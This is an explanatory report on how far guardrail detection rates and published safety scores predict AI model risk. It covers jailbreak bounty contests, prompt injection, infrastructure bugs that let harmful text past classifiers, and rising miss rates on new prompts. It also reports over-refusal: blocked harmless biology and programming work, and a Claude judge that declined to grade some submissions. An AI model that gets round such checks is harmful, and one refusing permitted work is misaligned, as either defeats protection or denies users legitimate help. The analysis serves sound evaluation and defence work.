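# How reliable runtime guardrails and published safety scores are as measures of AI model risk

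## What guardrails and safety scores are

Runtime guardrails and published safety scores are the two kinds of evidence an organisation usually sees about an AI model's dangers before deploying it. A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs and can block or change them. A safety score is a number or grade that summarises a model's results on one or more safety tests. Vendors tend to quote a detection rate when they sell guardrails, and developers and ranking bodies publish safety scores, often as league tables. Both figures come from tests already run, but the organisation wants to know what may go wrong when its own customers and staff use the system.

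A bank choosing a language model for a customer-service assistant might consult two documents. The first is a product page for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS says the service helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content, the same figure it gave in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). The second is *Toward a safer future* (2026), a ranking of models from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes such rankings. The company offers it to help "users and decision-makers" choose a model.

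The bank can't conclude much from either figure alone. "Up to 88%" is a best case, so the filter missed at least 12 of every 100 harmful items in whatever material AWS used. The figure also doesn't measure how many ordinary customers the filter would turn away. The league table covers models that nobody has yet connected to a bank's systems.

Bedrock Guardrails is a typical hosted guardrail. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service checks user prompts and model answers, but not the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. Other guardrails are models that a buyer can download and run, such as the safety classifier in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, which has three billion parameters and handles more than text. A guardrail is separate from the model's own refusals, which come from training and stay with the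 model wherever it is run. Vendors and testers often use the word "safeguards" for both. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, the research nonprofit FAR.AI uses it to cover refusal training, filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning.

A jailbreak is an attack in which someone writes an input to get a response that the model's developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them.

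A safety score starts from a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for judging whether each response is safe. A well-known example is AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 confidential prompts across 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. A group of language models judges whether each response violates the rules, and the share of violations determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. The designers wanted a single grade so that non-technical people could settle questions such as "Should I buy this system?" The Artificial Analysis score combines five evaluations into one number. It rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

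Developers usually report their own results in a system card, the document that describes the tests and safeguards of a model they release. Anthropic published one in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies, not particular models, though a buyer could easily mistake its grades for safety scores.

### How the two came about

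Guardrails for chatbots grew out of the tools that websites used to moderate posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why those tools were poorly suited to chatbots. They relied on small models, did not distinguish between a user's prompt and the model's reply, and each enforced one fixed policy. Customers could use them only through a vendor's interface, so they could not retrain them for a new use. In December 2023, the team at Meta released Llama Guard, one of the first guardrail models with open weights. They built it from a seven-billion-parameter language model and a modest dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of which they kept for evaluation. Anyone could download it and swap in a different written policy.

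By 2024 there were many safety benchmarks, but developers did not agree on which ones to run. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. *HELM Safety*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2024, tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks, covering six categories of risk. Its table of previously reported results shows that for 13 of the 24 models, neither the developer nor the makers of the benchmarks had reported a result on any of the five.

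MLCommons, which was working on the same problem, released a trial version of its benchmark, v0.5, in 2024 and then AILuminate. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the people who built v0.5 kept a list of ways it could give users "a false sense of safety", and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for AILuminate. People have therefore doubted these scores from the start, including some of the people who make them, who are among the best informed.

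Independent trackers arrived in 2026. FAR.AI launched a leaderboard on 29 July that ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak. The four models in the first round differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Artificial Analysis followed on 1 December with its index of refusals, which weighs refusals against helpful answers. Because the two rankings measure different things, a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either being wrong, though a casual reader may take both as rankings of how safe models are.

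### The model and the deployed system

Strictly speaking, a model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. The bank's customers will deal with a deployed system, which consists of the model, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the guardrails, the tools the model can call and the people who use it. Changing any of these may change the system's behaviour, even though the model's name stays the same.

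Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records three kinds of access to GPT-5 that OpenAI gave outside evaluators before release: the ordinary interface with its normal filters, a version with the safety filters switched off, and a "helpful-only" or base version with no filters and no training to avoid harm. A refusal rate from any of these could be reported under the name "GPT-5", but only the rate from the ordinary interface would come close to what a paying customer gets. Even that test would not include the customer's own prompt and tools.

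League tables can also rank bare models alongside developers' services, which may include extra safeguards. Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services, and ran open-weight models locally with no safety classifiers around them. The company chose this setup because it is how a motivated wrongdoer would reach each model. That seems right, since someone with bad intentions who has downloaded the weights will leave the filter off. But if the bank runs an open-weight model behind a good guardrail, its system may be much safer than the model's place in the table suggests. Ghosh and colleagues list the same difficulty among AILuminate's limitations. They tested some systems through interfaces where the developer could have added further safeguards, and they advise anyone who installs an open model to also install the filters its provider recommends.

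The opposite mistake, treating a good result for the bare model as a result for a system that does much more, is probably more dangerous. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, the HELM Safety responses on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones, came from models running without a system prompt. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 143 of them (68%) rely on single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. If a model reads no outside documents during a test, the test can't show whether those documents could compromise it through prompt injection. If the same model is then given the bank's inbox and access to customer accounts, it can fail in ways the score didn't measure.

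OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which the company evaluates "both models and safeguards" at each stage and changes which protections it relies on as a model moves from training to release. During training, it relies more on sandboxing (running the model in a sealed environment) and monitoring. After release, it relies more on the model's own trained behaviour and the controls around it. Evidence that a model was safe to train in a sealed environment is therefore poor evidence that it is safe to connect to a bank's payment system.

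### Risk, and what a score can support

In everyday talk hazard, harm and risk are much the same thing. Safety engineers keep them apart, and Ghosh and colleagues follow definitions from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that also sets standards on AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. In the simplest version one multiplies them:

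risk = likelihood × severity

Suppose the bank's assistant insults a customer once in every 1,000 conversations, and each insult costs £10 to put right. Suppose it also reveals one customer's account details to another once in every million conversations, at a cost of £100,000. Over a million conversations, the insults cost £10,000 and the leak costs £100,000, so the leak carries ten times the risk. Yet insults would make up almost all the failures in a test that counts every failure equally. Most benchmarks count this way. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues examined, 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Ghosh and colleagues say that their categories apply to hazardous content in responses, and that they did not develop them to assess the risk of actual harm.

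Whether a buyer can rely on a score depends on the claim it has to support. The most modest claim is that model A is safer than model B. This requires that both models took the same test under the same conditions, that the difference between them is larger than the test's error, and that the test covers harms the buyer cares about. The comparison can still be right when the measurements are fairly inaccurate. For example, if A gives a bad answer to 1% of the test prompts and B to 2%, an overly strict automatic judge might report 2% and 4%. Both rates are double the true ones, but A still comes out ahead, and by the right ratio. AILuminate relies on this. Its judge wrongly marks many safe responses as unsafe, but most of its grades compare a system with a reference scored by the same judge, so much of the error cancels. Some error remains, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the error band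 around a result can span more than one grade. If the judge is stricter about one model's writing style, even the ranking may be wrong.

A buyer who wants to predict how often failures will occur needs much more evidence than one who is comparing two models. The judge's errors affect the estimate in full, because they can't cancel out as they can in a comparison. The test prompts also have to resemble what real users will send, in roughly the same proportions. MLCommons paid contractors to write AILuminate's prompts, all of which are meant to draw out a bad response, whereas most of the bank's customers want to know their balance. The benchmark also leaves out expert attackers, against whom its designers expect a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses. The real failure rate could therefore be far below the test's or well above it. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results an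 "observed frequency" and keeping the word "probability" for estimates that take real conditions into account.

The most demanding claim is that a particular failure will never occur, and no number of passed tests can establish it. If a system handled 12,000 prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 1 in 4,000 (three divided by the number of trials). That is up to 250 failures in a million prompts of the same kind, and an attacker would also try other kinds. AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, allows up to 0.1% of responses to break the rules, or 12 in 12,000.

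The organisations that publish scores mostly agree that a good score doesn't prove a model is safe. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that a good grade indicates risk as low as or lower than that of a reference model, "not that it is risk free". FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, but adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". If the bank needs to be sure that its assistant never moves money, the assistant's design is better evidence than a score, because an assistant with no connection to the payment system can't make a payment, whatever anyone types. Someone still has to check that the connection is absent. OpenAI, for example, trains its frontier models with no live internet access but still has teams of its strongest models look for a way out.

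In measurement theory, construct validity is whether a test measures the attribute that its name claims. AILuminate has a category for specialised advice, which includes financial advice, so a bank would naturally look there first. A response passes in that category if it includes a disclaimer and suggests consulting a professional, and labellers are told to ignore whether the advice is correct. An assistant that gave customers wrong information about their pensions would get full marks if it always included both. The category measures whether responses include these warnings, but its name would lead most buyers to expect a measure of the advice's accuracy.

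Predictive validity is whether a test result forecasts what happens later in real use. To check it, someone would have to take the scores of many systems at release, count the harmful incidents per million conversations over the following year, and see whether the systems with better scores had fewer of them. A test might pass this check without measuring what it is named for. Perhaps developers who train their systems to add disclaimers are also careful about everything else. A higher score for disclaimers would then predict fewer complaints about pension advice, even though the test doesn't measure the quality of that advice. Nobody can know whether this is so without the incident data. Yu and colleagues found that few benchmarks attempt to link scores to real-world outcomes. The exception they single out is MEDFAIR, a medical benchmark whose makers could tie their fairness measures to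 established measures of clinical performance.

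## How a guardrail decides and how its errors are counted

A guardrail either allows or blocks each prompt, answer or action it checks. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the guardrail makes this decision from a prompt, a response or the model's internal state, and after a block the user gets a stock refusal in place of the answer. Having only two possible results makes guardrails easier to test than most things in AI safety. If people have already sorted a set of items into harmful and harmless, anyone can run the guardrail on them and count its mistakes. However, some of the most popular ways of summarising that count depend heavily on what share of the items were harmful.

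### One request through the system

Suppose the bank does connect its assistant to the payment system, and a customer types, "Your fraud team just rang and told me to move my savings to a safe account. Please do it now." The customer is the victim of a common scam.

The input check comes first. It looks for abuse, dangerous topics and signs of a jailbreak, finds none, and lets the message through. If it had blocked the message, the model wouldn't have run, which would have prevented an answer and saved computing costs. A good input check also covers everything else that goes into the model, because prompt injections arrive in documents and web pages. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on its Fable models cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A user can therefore be blocked because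 of text they never typed.

The model then writes a reply, and an output check examines it. The check can wait for the full reply, which gives it the most information but makes the customer wait too, or it can score the reply while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a streaming check that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system cuts the reply off if the estimate gets too high, but the user may already have read part of it.

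Checking both inputs and outputs stops more attacks than checking inputs alone. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that hired testers had written to break their system. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of these attacks succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

Neither check would do much for the customer with the savings, because the harm is in the transfer, not in the message or the assistant's polite reply. A language model can't move money by itself. It writes a structured request that names a function and gives details such as the payee and the amount, and the bank's software carries it out. A tool-call check examines the request before that happens. It can be a few lines of ordinary code that hold the payment and alert a member of staff if the payee is new and the amount is over £500.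 Whatever the tool sends back becomes new input for the model, so the bank should check that too.

The operator also has to decide what happens after a block. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked Fable request goes by default to one of the company's less capable Opus models, and the user sees a notice. Companies that build on Anthropic's programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code and a stop reason, so software that checks only that code could treat a block as a normal reply.

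### The main kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails are pattern rules: lists of forbidden words, templates that match card numbers, limits on payments. They need very little computation and always give the same result for the same input. But they don't take meaning into account, so a rule against the word "kill" will block a programmer who wants to kill a process and miss a threat phrased another way. Wang and colleagues describe a slightly more sophisticated rule, the perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a string of text is. It works on attacks that contain gibberish but fails on attacks in ordinary prose.

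Trained classifiers, such as PromptGuard, OpenAI's Moderation service and Shieldstral, have learned from labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. They can recognise a threat even if its wording isn't on any list. But they learn their categories in training, so a bank that wants to block something new, such as tips on hiding income from a lender, may need the classifier retrained on new examples.

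An LLM judge is more flexible. The operator writes a policy in plain language, and a language model decides whether a message breaks it. But running a second language model on the traffic costs money and adds delay. Llama Guard falls between a trained classifier and an LLM judge, because it is trained as a classifier but its policy can be replaced. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers they had trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku with three judges made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less. Anthropic was testing its own invention, but the lower cost, at least, is to be expected from a smaller model.

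Activation probes score a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token, rather than the text itself. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

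A bank that rents a closed model can't build a probe because it has no access to the model's activations. Only the developer or someone running an open-weight model can build one. A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested did nearly as well against attacks as a classifier that needs much more computation, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

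Even a guardrail that interpreted text perfectly would make mistakes, because people with very different purposes can send the same request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing that work and a poisoner might type the same question. Information about who is asking could reduce these mistakes, but someone would have to verify identities, which is a different and slower kind of safeguard.

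### When the check gives no answer

Guardrails sometimes crash or take too long. The operator can then either release the unchecked reply, which engineers call failing open, or withhold it, which they call failing closed. Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of harmful requests, wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and times out on 2% of all requests. If it fails open, the miss rate rises to 11.8%. If it fails closed, the miss rate falls to 9.8%, but almost 3% of harmless requests are now blocked. These figures assume that time-outs happen at random. If harmful requests time out more often than others, failing open raises the miss rate further.

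An LLM judge can also fail by refusing to judge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public contest in which a version of Claude graded whether the answers attackers extracted were detailed enough to be harmful. Claude declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those on one question. This judge was scoring a contest, but a product guardrail built on a safety-trained model could fail in the same way.

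A guardrail can fail even when its classifier works, because of bugs in the surrounding software. During Anthropic's first round of testing, one attacker seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the harmful replies, but a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag. Cunningham and colleagues later found the same problem in their own work and concluded that infrastructure bugs can amount to effective jailbreaks. A vendor's error rates for a classifier therefore don't fully apply to the product a buyer installs, and someone has to test the whole system once it's running.

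### Choosing the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot "How do I take money out of my mother's account?" and the question scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would block the question even if it came from a son who holds power of attorney, while a threshold of 0.7 would let the chatbot answer it even if it came from a thief. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the bank needs a better classifier or more information about the customer.

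Anthropic's 2025 procedure for choosing thresholds is fairly typical. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. For example, in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, the classifiers could raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. This method sets the limits on false alarms first and accepts the miss rate that results.

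A developer with a very dangerous model may do the reverse and block many harmless queries. Anthropic says it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. It calls the harmless material that gets blocked a "safety margin". In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to block less harmless material without, it hopes, a large increase in the amount of dangerous material that gets through.

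A streaming check compares a new score with the threshold at every token, and a single score above the threshold ends the reply, so a long harmless reply gives the classifier hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word was less likely to stop a conversation.

### Counting the errors

There are four possible outcomes: the guardrail blocks a harmful item, allows a harmful item, blocks a harmless item or allows a harmless item. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

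- miss rate = harmful items allowed ÷ all harmful items
- false alarm rate = harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items
- precision = harmful items blocked ÷ all items blocked
- accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where recall is 1 minus the miss rate

F1 is popular because it combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. Researchers often report F1 or accuracy on a test set in which about half the items are harmful. This is sensible for research, since three harmful items would be too few to measure how often a guardrail misses them, but harmful requests make up a smaller share of any bank's traffic.

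A guardrail with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would look excellent on a product page. The table shows its results on a balanced test and on a million real requests, assuming that 1,000 of them are harmful (a base rate of one in 1,000).

| | Balanced test (1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless) | Real traffic (1,000 harmful, 999,000 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful, allowed | 100 | 100 |
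| Harmless, blocked | 10 | 9,990 |
| Harmless, allowed | 990 | 989,010 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 94.2% | 15.1% |

The guardrail has the same miss rate and false alarm rate in both columns, but its precision is much lower when harmful requests are rare, because 1% of the many harmless requests is far more than 90% of the few harmful ones. About eleven of every twelve requests it blocks are then harmless. If bank staff reviewed every block at two minutes each, they would spend around 360 hours confirming 900 harmful requests.

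Accuracy is misleading in the other direction. It rises to 99%, but a guardrail that blocked nothing would score 99.9%.

Guardrails often do worse on kinds of input they weren't trained on. If the miss rate on real traffic were 65% instead of 10%, the guardrail would catch 350 harmful requests and let 650 through. It would still block 9,990 harmless ones, so precision would fall to about 3%. Accuracy would fall only from 98.99% to 98.94%, a change too small to notice on a dashboard, even though more than six times as many harmful requests got through.

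For any other case, with base rate b, miss rate m and false alarm rate f, the formula is:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When harmful requests are rare, precision depends much more on the false alarm rate than on the miss rate. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to zero would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05% would raise it to 64%. To calculate precision, a buyer needs both error rates and an estimate of how much of its own traffic is harmful.

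A guardrail with low precision can still be worth using, depending on how much harm its errors do. Ten thousand false alarms are tolerable if each one delays a customer by a few seconds and each miss could kill someone, but not if each one freezes somebody's wages. Like most benchmark scores, these measures also leave out severity. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of getting round safeguards and found that both also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the guardrail may therefore get a poor answer, but it still counts as a miss, just as a good answer would.

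### Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic has published the best-documented case of a developer measuring both sides of this trade-off, partly on its own customers' traffic. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Language models then generate large numbers of examples of both kinds of content, and translate and disguise them in various ways. The company trains classifiers on these examples.

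Sharma and colleagues tested the first version by offering a prize of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But this prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it.

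The team then expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. With rules that covered only chemical weapons, the new system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic noted that it was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. With the broader rules used for the prototype, the false alarm rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Both figures are far below the earlier 44%.

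Anthropic tested the new system on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated. 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place, which implies that the classifiers missed about one in twenty of the attacks that got past the model. The 0.38-point increase in refusals and the 3,000 hours of unsuccessful red-teaming come from different systems, so they shouldn't be combined. A buyer needs both error rates from the same version at the same threshold.

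Human attackers did better than the results on generated prompts would suggest. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. It counted 339 serious participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The system held for five days, then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, since an automatic grader showed participants when they were making progress and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the 4.4% figure comes from a fixed list of attacks, so it doesn't measure how often people would succeed if they could keep trying new ones.

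The output classifier examined the reply without the question, and testers found replies that looked innocent alone but harmful next to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues built an "exchange" classifier that takes in both together, which increased computation by half. To reduce the computation, they put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, a probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to make the decision. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 go to the larger classifier and about 500 end in a refusal. This design handles the base-rate problem well because a false alarm from the probe uses a little computing time and the user never finds out.

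Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
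| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most convincing result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing, against 23.7% for the 2025 system. The security gain is harder to judge. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate in the table, but with only one event, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about five times higher, and the top of that range is worse than the first design's rate. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK and US governments' AI testing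 institutes and FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as "an 87% drop" from the original system, which implies a comparison with 0.38%. In the table, the drop from the first design is a little under a third, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05% and is probably lower. Nobody can calculate the precision without knowing what the flagged queries contained.

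For the first two designs, the team set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, these thresholds refused 0.073% and 0.038%. So the same threshold can produce quite different refusal rates even on two collections of everyday chat.

### How often the Fable 5 safeguards fire

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a wider set of classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers). In its launch post, Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they fire in less than 5% of sessions on average.

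The 5% figure is a hundred times the 0.05% figure, but it counts sessions rather than queries, and a session may contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries and each query had a 0.25% chance of setting off a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include at least one query that did. The Fable classifiers also cover many more subjects. Both figures include requests that the safeguards were right to catch, so neither is a false alarm rate.

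The definition of a false alarm also depends on who is counting. In its documentation for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". The company intends to block much of virology because the same work can help make a vaccine or a weapon. By that definition, repeatedly giving a vaccine researcher answers from the weaker model is not a false positive.

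Anthropic has since reduced blocks in some areas and increased them in others. It reports that the August retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. A few weeks earlier, it had trained a new filter after outsiders found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Decoder, that filter also rejected harmless programming tasks more often. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still triggered more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. On *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the newest version, Anthropic still warns that many queries on biology and cybersecurity will go to Opus models.

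Telling users about a block can lead to more false alarms. At launch, Anthropic also had a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5's answers less useful to people developing rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that a visible safeguard is easier to probe and work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false positives for a while. An operator can aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, but its customers then can't tell whether a bad answer is the model's best effort, which seems a serious drawback even if the error rate is lower.

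An average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often any one customer will trigger a guardrail. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, which normally sent the questions Fable 5 refused on to Opus 4.8. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures instead, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. These tests came before the August retraining, so the gap may be smaller now. The bank's customers, who mostly ask about balances and mortgages, would probably trigger the Fable classifiers in far fewer than 5% of sessions. A pharmaceutical company with the same contract and the same published figure could trigger them throughout the day.

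## Why guardrails do worse on inputs they were not tested on

Anthropic could check its classifiers against its own customers' traffic, but many guardrail makers test on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. A buyer then has to guess how well the results apply to its own users. When several researchers tested guardrails on material from outside the usual collections, miss rates often rose sharply, though the size of the rise and the reasons for it are less certain than they appear from some of the headline figures.

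### Ten open guardrails and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. The table gives accuracy on both sets for the nine models that Young compares this way, ordered from highest to lowest accuracy on the new prompts.

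| Guardrail | New prompts | Public prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 51.0% | 60.9% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49.7% | 56.2% | 6.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 46.9% | 84.8% | 37.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 41.5% | 87.1% | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 33.8% | 91.0% | 57.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 29.7% | 57.5% | 27.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 27.6% | 66.2% | 38.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 24.8% | 51.1% | 26.2 |
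| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 24.1% | 64.8% | 40.6 |

A buyer should care about how accurate a guardrail is on new prompts. Young instead recommends judging guardrails by how much their accuracy falls between public and new prompts, which seems a mistake because it would put IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first. That model's accuracy had little room to fall, since it was right on barely half of either set, and it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell much further, but it was nearly the same as the 5B model's on the new prompts and far higher on the public ones.

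Accuracy is also hard to compare across the two sets because they contain different proportions of harmless and harmful prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guardrail that allows nearly everything will have much lower accuracy on the new set, even if it is no worse at spotting harm. This explains almost all of the fall for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B. Over the whole test, it allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. If those two rates had been the same in both sets, its accuracy would still have dropped from about 51% to 27%.

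The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B predicts a fall of only three points, so most of its 57-point fall needs another explanation. It missed about 10% of the harmful public prompts, but it must have missed between 64% and 71% of the harmful new ones, depending on how it classified the ten harmless prompts.

Two of the guardrails sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young warns that a guardrail could produce harmful text this way. In most products the user never sees the guardrail's output, so the more likely problem is that the product's software receives an answer it can't read as "safe" or "unsafe". The request then goes through if the system fails open and is blocked if it fails closed. Wang and colleagues didn't see this behaviour when they sent 203 prompt injections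 to guardrails built on language models, so it may be specific to certain models or to Young's setup.

The study has other weaknesses. Young worked alone, wrote the new prompts for the study, and ran each prompt once per model. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, which is much smaller than Qwen3Guard's fall but larger than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's. The format of the instructions around each prompt also affected some models. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven formats, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one point. Some figures are also inconsistent. In one passage Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lets through 12.5% of harmful prompts, but the main results imply about half, perhaps because answers that fit neither verdict count as errors in only one of the two places.

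Some of the labels are also debatable. The examples Young prints from the new set include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a grieving customer's request for a late refund. A guardrail that let these through was arguably correct.

Young suspects contamination, meaning that the guardrails' makers trained them on some of the public test prompts, but accepts that the study can't prove it. The difference could also arise because the new prompts are less blunt than most public ones. The guardrails made errors on 9% to 28% of prompts, depending on the category, in JailbreakBench, a public collection of mostly direct requests. They made errors on 77% to 97% of prompts in the main categories of new prompts. Separating the two explanations would require testing the guardrails on equally subtle prompts that have been public for years.

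### Memorised prompts and accidental clues

Contamination can make a guardrail look better than it is. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents a rival detector, reports that ProtectAI v2, an open detector of prompt injections, got a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlaps with public data. On 200 items that ProtectAI v2's makers couldn't have trained on, its F1 was zero because it caught none of the harmful ones. But those items were plain requests, half of them harmful, rather than the injections it was built to find. The zero may therefore reflect the change of task, even if memorisation explains the perfect score.

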